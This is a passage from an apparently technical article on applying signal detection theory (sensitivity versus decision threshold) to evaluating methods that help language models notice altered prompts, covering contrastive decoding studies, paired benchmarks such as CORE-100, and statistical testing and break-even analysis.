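A model can find more alterations without getting better at telling altered inputs from unaltered ones. Suppose a model without any literal-prompt method flags 30% of altered inputs and raises false alarms on 5% of unaltered ones. With the method, it flags 55% of altered inputs, but false alarms rise to 17%. By the standard measure from signal detection theory, the model tells the two kinds of input apart no better than before and only needs less evidence to flag an input as altered.

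### Sensitivity and the decision threshold

Signal detection theory separately measures how well an observer can tell two kinds of case apart and how readily the observer reports one of them. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* applies it to airport screening. Bags that contain a forbidden item show more evidence of one, on average, than bags that don't, but the two groups overlap because a hair dryer can look suspicious and a knife can be hard to see. The screener reports a bag when the evidence passes a threshold. With a lower threshold, the screener catches more knives but also stops more harmless bags.

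For alterations, the hit rate is the share of altered inputs that the model treats as altered, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for unaltered inputs. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

where z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The result is the distance between the average evidence from altered and unaltered inputs, in standard deviations. A model that can't tell them apart has a d′ of 0. The threshold's position is

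c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

and a higher c means that the model is more reluctant to report an alteration.

| | Hits | False alarms | z(hits) | z(false alarms) | d′ | c | Hits minus false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method off | 30% | 5% | −0.52 | −1.64 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 25 points |
| Method on | 55% | 17% | 0.13 | −0.95 | 1.08 | 0.41 | 38 points |

The threshold dropped by two thirds of a standard deviation, while d′ stayed near 1.1.

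*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) gives a shortcut for interpreting such results. If hits and false alarms rise together, the model's threshold for responding has probably dropped. If false alarms rise while hits fall, the model has probably lost sensitivity. The shortcut can miss a real improvement, though, because a method could lower the threshold and raise sensitivity at the same time.

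### Why simple subtraction gives a different answer

Hits minus false alarms, shown in the last column of the table, rose from 25 to 38 points, which seems to contradict d′. The two measures make different assumptions about what happens when only the threshold moves. *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* explains that each measure implies a curve of possible hit and false-alarm rates, called an ROC curve. All points on one curve have the same sensitivity and differ only in bias.

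Simple subtraction fits a model that either recognizes an input for certain or guesses blindly. If such a model guesses "altered" more often, both rates rise by the same number of points, so the difference between them stays fixed. The formula for d′ assumes graded evidence that follows two bell curves of equal width. Starting from 30% hits and 5% false alarms, each assumption predicts a different hit rate once a lower threshold has raised false alarms to 17%:

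| Assumption | Hits expected from the lower threshold alone | What 55% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Certain recognition or blind guessing | 42% | Better detection |
| Bell curves, with evidence from altered inputs spread more widely | 46% | Better detection |
| Bell curves of equal width (d′) | 57% | No better detection |

Graded evidence is the more plausible assumption for a language model, which calculates probabilities, but the assumption of equal widths is doubtful. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three open models on factual questions, using the probability of each answer as the evidence that it was correct. The evidence was more spread out for correct answers than for incorrect ones in all 42 conditions. The ratio of the incorrect width to the correct width, estimated from the slope of a transformed ROC curve, ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. The middle row of the table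 uses a ratio of 0.6. *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time* warns of the same problem in experiments with people.

Two pairs of rates therefore can't show whether a method improves detection. A better test measures the model without the method at several thresholds, for instance by asking how confident it is that each input is altered. If the method's result lies above the curve through these measurements, detection has improved. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it as the chance that a randomly chosen altered input gives more evidence of alteration than a randomly chosen unaltered one, so 0.5 means the model does no better than guessing.

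### Crude pushes toward "Yes"

The clearest evidence on what contrastive decoding does comes from image models that answer questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" In the POPE benchmark, the image contains the object for half of the questions. Models sometimes invent objects typical of the scene, and visual contrastive decoding (VCD) is supposed to prevent this by subtracting the model's response to a distorted copy of the image.

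*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) compared VCD with two methods that could not correct the model's perception. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changed the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" were close. The table gives results for LLaVA-v1.5-7B on two sets of questions, in percent except for d′. The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracy and share of "Yes" answers. A "Yes" counts as a hit if the object is present and as a false alarm if it is absent.

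| Questions | Method | Accuracy | "Yes" when present | "Yes" when absent | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | Greedy decoding | 87.1 | 76.3 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| | VCD | 88.6 | 85.0 | 7.8 | 2.5 |
| | "Yes" prompt | 87.6 | 77.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| | "Yes" in close cases | 89.6 | 83.8 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| GQA, adversarial | Greedy decoding | 80.9 | 84.8 | 23.0 | 1.8 |
| | VCD | 78.0 | 91.3 | 35.3 | 1.7 |
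| | "Yes" prompt | 80.5 | 86.4 | 25.4 | 1.8 |
| | "Yes" in close cases | 76.4 | 92.3 | 39.5 | 1.7 |

On the first set, VCD raised accuracy by 1.5 points because the model missed fewer of the objects that were present, although it also named absent objects almost four times as often. On the second set, the model already said "Yes" too often, and pushing it further toward "Yes" lowered accuracy. Answering "Yes" in close cases beat VCD in all nine combinations of three models and three COCO question sets.

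VCD pushes the model toward "Yes" because it subtracts a second run, on a distorted image, that leans toward "No". Yin and colleagues found that the model mostly overlooked objects in distorted images instead of inventing new ones. On the first set, it answered "Yes" to 28.2% of questions with distorted images and 39.2% with clear ones. In one example, the model counted four uncut fruits in a clear picture, then three, two and none as the noise increased.

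All of these methods used greedy decoding, so the plausibility constraint's effect on random sampling does not explain the gains.

### One constant for every question

Two methods with matching accuracy may still work differently, since VCD could have corrected some invented objects while introducing other errors. Bendre and colleagues tested this by measuring how far the contrast moved each answer. They ran LLaVA-v1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions about COCO images. The model answered "Yes" correctly 3,453 times and wrongly 257 times. A method that targets invented objects should push the 257 wrong answers away from "Yes" more than the correct "Yes" answers.

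VCD did not detect alterations better. The size of its push separated wrong answers from correct ones with an AUC of 0.523, and the 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.55 includes chance (0.5). VCD pushed 96.5% of the wrong answers further toward "Yes". The average push was 3.32 in log-odds for wrong answers and 3.60 for correct ones.

Two other methods separated the groups better but still had little useful effect. SID, which removes most of the image data in its second run, reached an AUC of 0.691. It pushed both groups toward "Yes", though less strongly when the object was absent. ICD, which adds a disruptive instruction, reached 0.639, but its average push differed between the groups by only 0.11 log-odds. The model's typical lead for "Yes" was 3.16, so a difference that small could rarely change an answer.

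An AUC near 0.5 could also mean that the test was not sensitive enough. To check this, Bendre and colleagues built an artificial push from the model's internal signals about whether the object was present, and it had an AUC of about 0.89 on the same test. They also calculated that the test would have detected a targeted effect 24 times smaller than VCD's average push. The model therefore contained the information needed for a real correction, but VCD's push did not reflect it.

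A second control dropped the contrast and added one constant to the log-odds of "Yes" on every question. The best constant, 0.84, gave 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding and 85.04% for VCD. A constant contains no information about any picture, so it can only move the threshold for answering "Yes".

The best constant has an unfair advantage because the researchers chose it using the same questions they scored it on. A fairer comparison replaced VCD's push on each question with VCD's average push, 1.23, which needed no tuning for accuracy and still scored 86.48%. The variation in VCD's push from one picture to the next was supposed to correct hallucinations, but it made the results worse. For ICD, using the average push lowered accuracy by 0.11 points.

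These measurements cover only one model and one benchmark. The case against ICD is also weaker than the case against VCD. In the five-choice test by Chen, Li and colleagues described earlier, every option named an object, so a general push toward "Yes" could not help. VCD again did badly, but ICD nearly always favored the correct object. ICD may provide useful information that does not show up in yes-or-no answers.

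### How far this applies to text

Text questions usually have no single token, such as "Yes", that a method could favor every time. CAD makes "Three" more likely on one question and "Richard" on another, so adding a constant to one token's score could not reproduce its effect. The closest equivalent would be a fixed penalty on the familiar answer, and no study described here has compared CAD with that control.

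Published scores can still look like a threshold shift. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama3-70B, CAD raised accuracy when the passage conflicted with the model's knowledge and lowered it when the two agreed. If correct answers on the conflicting passages count as hits and errors on the agreeing passages count as false alarms, d′ is 1.2 both with and without CAD. But many of CAD's errors are run-on or cut-off answers, which a model can give without suspecting any alteration, so the equal d′ values may be a coincidence.

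Image captions are closer to ordinary text because the model writes freely. Bendre and colleagues checked whether the contrast raised or lowered object names among the ten most likely next tokens at each step. In seven of nine combinations of model and method, it either raised most real and most invented objects or lowered most of both. The one clear exception was SID on LLaVA-v1.5-7B, which raised 58.7% of real objects and lowered 61.2% of invented ones. So contrast can be selective in free text, though it usually was not in this test.

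Changes to decoding can also break the assumptions behind the measure. Cacioli tested temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's sampling is, and expected it to change only the threshold. Raising it moved the threshold but also raised AUC by 0.07 to 0.15. The models had not become more knowledgeable, and one model's accuracy on trivia fell from 59.2% to 33.6% over the same range. A screener who lowers the threshold is still looking at the same bag, but a higher temperature changes which answer the model writes, and so does contrastive decoding.

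A text model's threshold can move separately from its sensitivity. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied decisions about whether to act, such as whether a request calls for a software tool. Two models had almost the same accuracy on one benchmark, but gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool, while Phi-3.5-mini used it most of the time. The researchers then trained four models to imitate copies of themselves whose internal activity had been shifted toward "Yes". The models became readier to act on six other benchmarks, including two without yes-or-no answers, while their measured sensitivity stayed about the same. As with VCD, accuracy mostly rose where a model had been too reluctant to act and fell where it had been too ready.

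Instructions seem to work similarly. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of instruction. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. Excluding variation due to other factors, the kind of instruction explained 29% of the variation in the threshold, c, and 8% of the variation in d′. More specific instructions lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. Because the models replied in free text, this study is a closer parallel to prompt instructions than the image studies are. However, refusing a dangerous request is a different task from noticing an altered one, and the three leading commercial models answered only 28 to 30 requests per condition.

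Some instructions improve detection. *Beyond Belief* (2026) tested ways to make models less gullible about misinformation. A plain instruction to be skeptical raised GPT-OSS-20B's AUC from 0.726 to about 0.82, and a simple forewarning raised Gemma-2-27B's by 0.061. But even an unrelated message made Llama-3.1-8B more skeptical, with almost no change in AUC. An instruction's effect on sensitivity therefore has to be measured for each model.

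The nearest text equivalent of an alteration test is in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026), which tested 15 open models on pairs of medical notes. The notes in each pair differed in one sentence, which was correct in one note and contained an error in the other. The models saw each note separately. Gemma 3-4B flagged 94.2% of the notes with errors, but also 92.8% of the correct ones, so it barely distinguished between them (d′ of about 0.1).

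An instruction to prefer "no error" in unclear cases changed how often models flagged errors but did not make them good at detecting them. Seven models went from flagging at least 60% of the notes in at least one set to flagging under 40%. With or without the instruction, at least 13 of the 15 models judged both notes correctly in fewer than 25% of pairs, the rate expected from coin flips. GPT-5 mini, the only commercial model in the study, judged both correctly in 42.3% of pairs on the one set it was tested on.

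A threshold shift is easy to overlook when false alarms are rare. The models in RPCBench caught about half of the flawed requests and raised false alarms on 0.55% of ordinary ones. Suppose a warning raised the catch rate to 70% only by lowering the threshold for suspicion. If levels of suspicion for flawed and ordinary requests follow bell curves of equal width, false alarms would rise to about 2.2%, or from about 2 to 9 in 400 ordinary requests. In a test with only 50 ordinary requests, the expected number would rise from about 0.3 to 1.1, and the lower threshold could easily be mistaken for better detection.

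### When a lower threshold is worth having

A method that only moves the threshold can still be useful. A lawyer checking whether the other side has quietly changed a contract may be willing to read ten false reports to find one real change. In the opening example, the method catches 25 more of every 100 alterations and adds 12 false alarms per 100 unaltered inputs. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common alterations are and how much harm each kind of error does.

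| Share of inputs that are altered | The method pays off if a missed alteration costs more than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 48 false alarms |
| 13% | 3.2 false alarms |
| 50% | 0.48 false alarms |

The 13% is the share of questions with false presuppositions in the small sample of chatbot conversations described earlier. If that share were 1%, only about 3% of the model's reports would be correct with the method on, compared with 6% with it off. A user of a general chatbot would soon stop reading the reports.

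Zhang and Beheshti make a similar case for medical notes. A model that flags too much could act as a first filter if a clinician reviews every flag, errors are common enough, and someone watches for alert fatigue, in which people begin to ignore warnings. The argument works best when the model only marks items for review. A literal-prompt method usually changes the answer itself, so a false alarm reaches the user as a wrong answer or a needless objection.

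If a task needs only a lower threshold, other methods can provide it with less computation than a second run of the model. Dong and colleagues used 50 labeled examples from each benchmark to choose a fixed bias on the answer token, which did as well as changing the model's internal activity in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. They also used the examples to decide which way to move the threshold. Always pushing toward action lowered accuracy in 12 of 25 combinations, compared with only one when the examples were used to set the direction and strength.

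Raising sensitivity required training on correct answers. In the same study, this training raised accuracy on new questions of the same type by 17 to 24 points, while moving the threshold raised it by one to five. The gain in sensitivity did not carry over reliably to the other benchmarks.

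## How should tests pair altered and unaltered inputs?

A test made up only of altered inputs can't distinguish a model that notices the alteration from one that avoids the familiar answer everywhere. For example, when a Mastodon user put the car-wash question mentioned earlier to four chat assistants in February 2026, all four recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash. A model that says "drive" may have worked this out, or it may favor driving in general. To find out which, the tester can ask whether to walk or drive to the same car wash to buy a gift card.

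*The Model Says Walk* builds a full test method on such pairs, but its prompts target unstated constraints rather than literal reading. The text never mentions that the car must come along, so the model has to supply that fact from background knowledge, and an instruction to read literally could make its answers worse. The scores therefore don't directly measure how much harm literal-prompt methods do, but the same test design works for both problems.

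### A right answer for the wrong reason

The researchers measured how strongly seven open models preferred "walk" to "drive" at 14 distances from 10 m to 100 km, both for a trip to the car wash and for a trip to buy coffee, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. A model that based its choice on the errand would favor driving to the car wash at every distance, but none of the seven based its choice on the errand. Their preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way for both trips, and it was lower for the car wash by a roughly constant amount.

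GPT-OSS-120B was the only model to answer "drive" in the original test. But even for coffee 10 m away, it preferred walking by only 0.9 in log-odds, so the car wash's average shift of 2.5 was enough to change its answer to driving. The other six models started with a stronger preference for walking and switched to driving only at distances between 200 m and 3 km. Accuracy on the car-wash question alone would suggest that GPT-OSS-120B uses reasoning that the others lack.

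### Selectivity, over-activation and balanced accuracy

Each pair has an Active version, in which the unstated constraint applies, and a Removed version, in which a small edit lifts it. Let p_A be the probability that the model chooses the action the constraint calls for, such as driving, in the Active version. Let p_R be the probability that it chooses the same action in the Removed version, where that action is wrong. Four measures follow:

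- Over-activation is p_R, the rate at which the model applies a constraint that is absent.
- Under-activation is 1 − p_A, the rate at which it misses a constraint that applies.
- Selectivity is S = p_A − p_R. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that answers both versions alike.
- Balanced accuracy is B = ½[p_A + (1 − p_R)], the average accuracy on the two versions, which equals (1 + S)/2.

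In a test of a literal-prompt method, the altered input replaces the Active version and the unaltered input replaces the Removed version. Under-activation then corresponds to prior override, and over-activation to answering an ordinary question as if it had been altered. Any increase in over-activation after the method is switched on is overcorrection.

A one-sided test reports only p_A. Subtracting balanced accuracy from it gives

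p_A − B = p_A − ½(1 + p_A − p_R) = ½[p_R − (1 − p_A)]

One-sided accuracy therefore overstates a model's performance whenever over-activation exceeds under-activation. It is higher than balanced accuracy by half the difference between the two rates. A model that always says "drive" scores 100% on the one-sided test, 50% on balanced accuracy and 0 on selectivity, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. A shift in the decision threshold can change selectivity even when d′ stays the same, which is a good reason to publish both rates alongside any combined score.

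### The 100 pairs of CORE-100

CORE-100 contains 100 everyday scenarios, each with an Active and a Removed version. In one scenario, the only change is from a couch to a lamp. Paired versions differ in length by a quarter of a word on average and never by more than two words.

Each scenario also has two longer versions. The Explicit version adds a clause that states the constraint without giving the answer ("the couch is far too heavy to carry"). The SalienceControl version adds an irrelevant clause of similar length and form, such as one about the couch's gray fabric cover. Comparing the two separates the effect of the information from the effect of a longer prompt. The irrelevant clause changed accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points. The relevant clause added 16 points over the irrelevant one for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B, 11 for Qwen3-32B and at most 7 for the other seven models.

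The researchers started with 141 candidate scenarios. Five people judged each version, and no one saw two versions of the same scenario. A scenario qualified only if at least four of the five agreed on the right action for each version and two auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed. The researchers fixed the scenarios before running any model on them.

Ten models then chose between two labeled actions, seven times per version. The table gives results for six of them, in percent.

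| Model | Accuracy on Active versions | Over-activation | Balanced accuracy | Rank, one-sided → paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3 | 11.7 | 93.8 | 2 (tied) → 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4 | 12.1 | 92.1 | 5 → 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3 | 16.7 | 91.3 | 2 (tied) → 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 18.4 | 90.8 | 1 → 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6 | 30.6 | 80.5 | 7 → 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4 | 39.4 | 70.5 | 10 → 10 |
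| People | 96.5 | 9.8 | 93.3 | |

All ten models over-activated more often than they under-activated, so one-sided accuracy overstated their performance by 4 to 11 points. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint and ranked first on the one-sided measure. But in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually chose the same action after the constraint was removed, and it ranked fourth when both versions were scored. The figures for people are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the same ratings to select the scenarios.

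The models still make the original car-wash error as well as the new one. When the hidden constraint was that an object had to be at the destination, they chose the right action in only 73% of Active samples, and GPT-5.4 did so in 47%. For the other kinds of constraint, the rate ranged from 92% to nearly 100%.

### Prompts that looked like fixes

The researchers tried three added instructions on four of the models: think step by step, list the conditions that must hold for the goal to succeed, and break the goal into the steps or resources it requires. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically reliable gain in selectivity. Breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 4 points, from an already high level. Six of the estimated changes in selectivity were negative.

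The instruction to list conditions had looked far better on HOB, a broader benchmark of 500 prompts from the same project. There, it raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly all ten times from 65.8% to 74.8%. HOB includes rewrites without the constraint, but it does not closely match them to the originals. On CORE-100, the same instruction raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on Active versions by only 0.4 points and its over-activation by 4.9 points. Selectivity fell by about 4 points, though the drop was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

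Pairing can't fully explain this disagreement, because GPT-5.4 improved on HOB prompts both with the constraint (by 10.6 points) and without it (by 12.1). The benchmarks also differ in other ways. Only 4 of the 100 HOB rewrites that the researchers checked were close enough to the original to meet CORE-100's standard, and HOB used a language model to grade free-form answers instead of scoring a selected option. An instruction can also score better under the ten-out-of-ten rule even if it only makes answers more consistent.

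Llama 4 Scout is a clearer example of a misleading average. With the instruction to list conditions, its overall HOB score rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but its score on prompts with a constraint, which the instruction was supposed to improve, fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The whole gain came from prompts without a constraint, where the score rose from 28.4% to 58.2%.

A fourth instruction told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the prompt was unavailable. The researchers kept it separate because it hints at the contrast being tested, and it did the most damage. DeepSeek R1's over-activation rose by 31 points, but its accuracy on Active versions hardly changed, so a test using only those versions would have shown almost no effect.

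*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used that kind of one-sided test. All 1,145 of its requests are impossible to carry out, such as one that relies on a slotted spoon to carry water. The best of 12 models avoided the trap in 54.8% of them. Three instructions to check for impossible premises, tested on two models, raised the rate considerably, and the researchers conclude that prompting can largely correct the failure. But the test could not detect whether the instructions harmed responses to ordinary requests, because it included none.

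### When both answers have to be right

Balanced accuracy averages over all questions, so it can't show whether a model answered both versions of the same item correctly. A stricter score counts a pair only if the model gets both versions right. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, Yang and Wang (2026) used this score on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair has a valid problem and a twin that is impossible because one value or assumption differs. In one twin, the load on a beam exceeds the load at which the beam would collapse.

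Models had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve". In a second format, Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked the model to name and explain the defect. They did not tell it to look for one. The table shows the number of problems under the first format, then under the second.

| Model | Pairs | Valid problems solved | Flawed problems rejected | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
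| Claude Opus 5 | 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 | 24 → 19 | 9 → 30 | 8 → 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 29 → 25 | 27 → 30 | 26 → 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 15 | 0 → 7 |

On flawed problems alone, the new format looks like an improvement for every model. With it, Sonnet 5.5 rejected three more flawed problems but solved four fewer valid ones, which left one fewer complete pair. Opus 4.8 solved five fewer valid problems but still had many more complete pairs. With 30 pairs or fewer, changes as small as Sonnet 5.5's could be chance, but the results show that even the answer format can make models worse at ordinary questions.

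### Grading both versions

Telling a judge what an item is testing can introduce errors. In *The Model Says Walk*, GPT-5.4 graded 480 CORE-100 responses in which the chosen action was already clear. When it received only the question, the right answer and the response, it graded all 480 correctly. When it also received the same background notes for every version of a scenario, including the constraint from the Active version, it still graded the other versions perfectly but marked 95 of 96 correct responses to Removed versions as wrong. With this judge, a nearly perfect model would appear to over-activate almost every time.

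The altered and unaltered versions of an input each need their own answer key, and people need to check the judge's grades on both. Human graders agreed with HOB's judge on 89% to 97% of responses to most kinds of prompt, but on only 75% to 87% when the constraint was absent. Chen and colleagues checked RPCBench's judges against people only on flawed requests.

The reason a model gives for rejecting a problem matters as well as the rejection itself. In Yang and Wang's test, the open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems and 14 valid ones, each time because the calculation was too hard to do by hand, so it had not detected the flaw in any of the 10. Three recent models failed to reject 12 of 90 flawed problems, but in 11 of those replies the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected problem and reported "solved". A grader that reads only the final status would miss these warnings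 and count the replies as failures to notice the flaw.

### A full test design

These results suggest the following design for a literal-prompt method.

1. Write pairs in which a minimal edit reverses the right answer. The two cars drive "toward each other" in one version and "away from each other" in the other. People who haven't seen the key should agree on both answers. Choose the pairs before running any model, because a set of questions that models are known to fail exaggerates how much there is to correct.
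2. Sort the items by what each model knows without help, as Jiang and colleagues did, since a model can't override the text with knowledge it lacks. If the method is meant for supplied passages, include passages that are wrong.
3. Run both versions with the method off, with a placebo and with the method on. For an instruction, the placebo is an irrelevant sentence of equal length, such as a remark about where the exercise comes from. For contrastive decoding, useful controls are the plausibility constraint without the contrast and, where answers are yes or no, a constant push of the same average size.
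4. Add a version of the altered input that points out the change, like the Explicit version in CORE-100. If the model fails even then, its problem is probably not prior override.
5. Collect all the answers over the same period and in mixed order, with several tries for each.
6. Label each wrong answer by type: the familiar answer, a false alarm, a refusal, another mistake, or a right answer that runs on or stops short. Count false alarms even when the final answer is correct, because a needless objection still bothers the user.
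7. Record the length of the answer, all generated tokens (including any reasoning the user doesn't see) and the time taken.

Tuning needs pairs that are separate from the test pairs and also include both the altered and unaltered inputs. If researchers choose α or the wording of an instruction using altered inputs alone, they will tend to pick the setting that pushes the model hardest toward the literal prompt.

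The layout for a single pair is small, though it multiplies quickly.

| | Altered input | Unaltered input |
|---|---|---|
| Method off | Prior overrides available to correct | The model's own errors and false alarms |
| Placebo | Effect of extra text or decoding changes | The same |
| Method on | Gain, after subtracting the placebo | Overcorrection, after subtracting the placebo |

One pair takes 24 answers, with four tries in each cell. The placebo result is the right comparison for learning why a method works, but the method-off row is the better baseline for deciding whether to use it, because users experience the method's total effect.

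The fifth step guards against changes in the model or the service. In three early runs, Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of Yang and Wang's 30 flawed problems. A day or so later it rejected 12, although the prompts and the reported model version were unchanged. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the served model had changed or its answers varied that much. If they had collected answers without the method on one day and answers with it on the other, they could have mistaken the drop for an effect of the method.

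### Close variants and repeated tries

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues at Google, shows a good way to handle the repeated tries. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family has one seed question and three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout. The ceiling score gives credit for success in at least one of four tries, and the floor score requires success in every try. The five leading models all had ceiling scores of 100% for whole families. Their floor scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with GPT-6.2 Astra the highest. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

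The floor also indicates how errors cluster. If a model got each answer right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, four tries at each of a family's four prompts would produce 16 right answers in only about 61% of families. The leading models are roughly that accurate on single tries but averaged 85.8% on the floor, so their errors must be concentrated in a minority of families.

An overcorrection test can use the same structure. If an instruction makes the model get the two-car problem wrong in one try out of four, and in only one wording, the error may be random variation. If the instruction makes it fail every try in every wording, the model is misreading that kind of question.

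Close variants can't replace altered twins, however, because rewording a question doesn't necessarily reverse the familiar answer. Only 21 of the 136 families belong to the two categories closest to prior override, in which models must manipulate symbols without regard to their meaning or follow instructions that go against their natural output.

The questions also don't represent everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong in four tries. The exam is therefore useful for finding weaknesses but not for estimating how often ordinary users encounter them.

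### McNemar's test and the bootstrap

In a paired test, the model answers the same questions with the method off and on, and the analysis should account for this pairing. McNemar's test does so by counting only the questions whose result changed. If the method had no effect, a changed result would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

In the earlier example, a method spoils ten right answers and repairs four wrong ones. A fair coin tossed 14 times gives a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time, so the net loss of six answers could easily be chance. If the method had spoiled six answers and repaired none, the net loss would be the same, but six tosses all land the same way only 3% of the time. Readers can't distinguish these cases from two accuracy scores, so a study should publish both the number of answers spoiled and the number repaired.

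McNemar's test requires a single right-or-wrong result for each question. With several tries per question, a bootstrap is more suitable. From a set of 800 pairs, the researcher draws 800 at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. The researcher then recalculates the effect and repeats the process thousands of times. The range of the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

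The draw must take whole pairs, keeping both versions and all tries together. Five tries at one question provide much less information than five different questions, so treating the tries as separate questions would make the interval too narrow. If a test also has several wordings of each pair, the draw should keep all of them together.

A study that tries many methods also needs a correction for multiple tests. With 12 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below the usual 5% threshold is 46%. *The Model Says Walk* applied the Holm correction to its 12 prompting results, multiplying the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11, and so on. This raised the smallest from 0.0032 to 0.038, which is still significant, and the second smallest from 0.0102 to 0.11, which is no longer significant.

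### How many questions can reveal a 2-point loss?

Let s be the share of ordinary questions that a method spoils and r the share that it repairs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the 5% level, McNemar's test needs about

n = 7.85 · (s + r)/(s − r)²

questions. The number depends on how many answers change in total as well as on the net loss.

| Spoiled | Repaired | Net loss | Unaltered questions needed |
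|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 2 points | 390 |
| 3% | 1% | 2 points | 790 |
| 4% | 2% | 2 points | 1,180 |
| 6% | 4% | 2 points | 1,960 |

An unpaired test, which gives the model different questions with and without the method, would need about 6,500 questions in each group if accuracy was around 80%.

The first row is too optimistic, because answers can change between identical runs. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) ran four models twice on 6,596 phrasings of school math problems, with greedy decoding and identical settings. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results changed, about equally often from right to wrong and from wrong to right. A harmless method could therefore appear to spoil 1% of answers and repair 1%. Adding a real loss of 2 points gives the second row of the table, so a test needs close to 800 unaltered questions. It needs more if the method also repairs some errors.

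Most tests in this field are much smaller. On the 158 text problems in RoR-Bench, a 2-point loss is about three problems. Even if an instruction turned three right answers wrong and fixed no wrong ones, the coin-toss probability would be 25%. Running each problem several times reduces random variation but can't make up for a narrow choice of problems.

A small test that finds no significant loss doesn't show that a method is safe. The confidence interval is more informative. If it runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 3, the test has not ruled out serious harm. To support a claim that the loss is under 2 points, the whole interval has to lie above −2.

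### The break-even share

The break-even shares given earlier for CAD and its variants follow from a simple formula. If a share q of inputs is altered, the net change in accuracy is

q · gain − (1 − q) · loss

This is zero when

q = loss/(loss + gain)

The method raises overall accuracy when the share is higher than this and lowers it when the share is lower. The table applies the formula to the literal-reading instruction that Yan and colleagues tested on RoR-Bench's text problems.

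| Model | Loss on unaltered problems | Gain on altered problems | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 37.5 | 11.0 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.9 | 6.1 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 6.7 | 5.3 | 56% |
| Average of all results | 3.2 | 5.1 | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.9 | 8.6 | 36% |
| GPT-4.5 | 1.9 | 10.6 | 15% |

The instruction improves Gemini 2.0 Pro's overall results only if more than three quarters of all questions are altered. It improves o1's overall results at any share of altered questions, because o1 did no worse on ordinary problems. MiniMax-Text-01 did worse on both kinds of problem, so the instruction doesn't help it at any share.

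The same model can have different break-even shares for different material. GPT-4.5's share rises from 15% on text to 38% on RoR-Bench's image problems.

The formula treats both errors as equally harmful. If spoiling a right answer is twice as bad as leaving a wrong one in place, GPT-4.5's break-even share on text rises from 15% to 26%. The sample is also small. GPT-4.5's loss of 1.9 points amounts to three of the 158 problems, and one problem more or fewer would move the break-even share by about 4 points.

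The actual share of altered inputs is just as uncertain. In the sample of 100 chatbot questions described earlier, about 13% contained a false presupposition. If altered questions were that common, the instruction would lower GPT-4.5's overall accuracy by about 0.3 points. But with a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be from about 8% to 21%, a range that includes GPT-4.5's break-even point. Deciding whether to use the instruction would therefore require labeling more real questions as well as running more test pairs.
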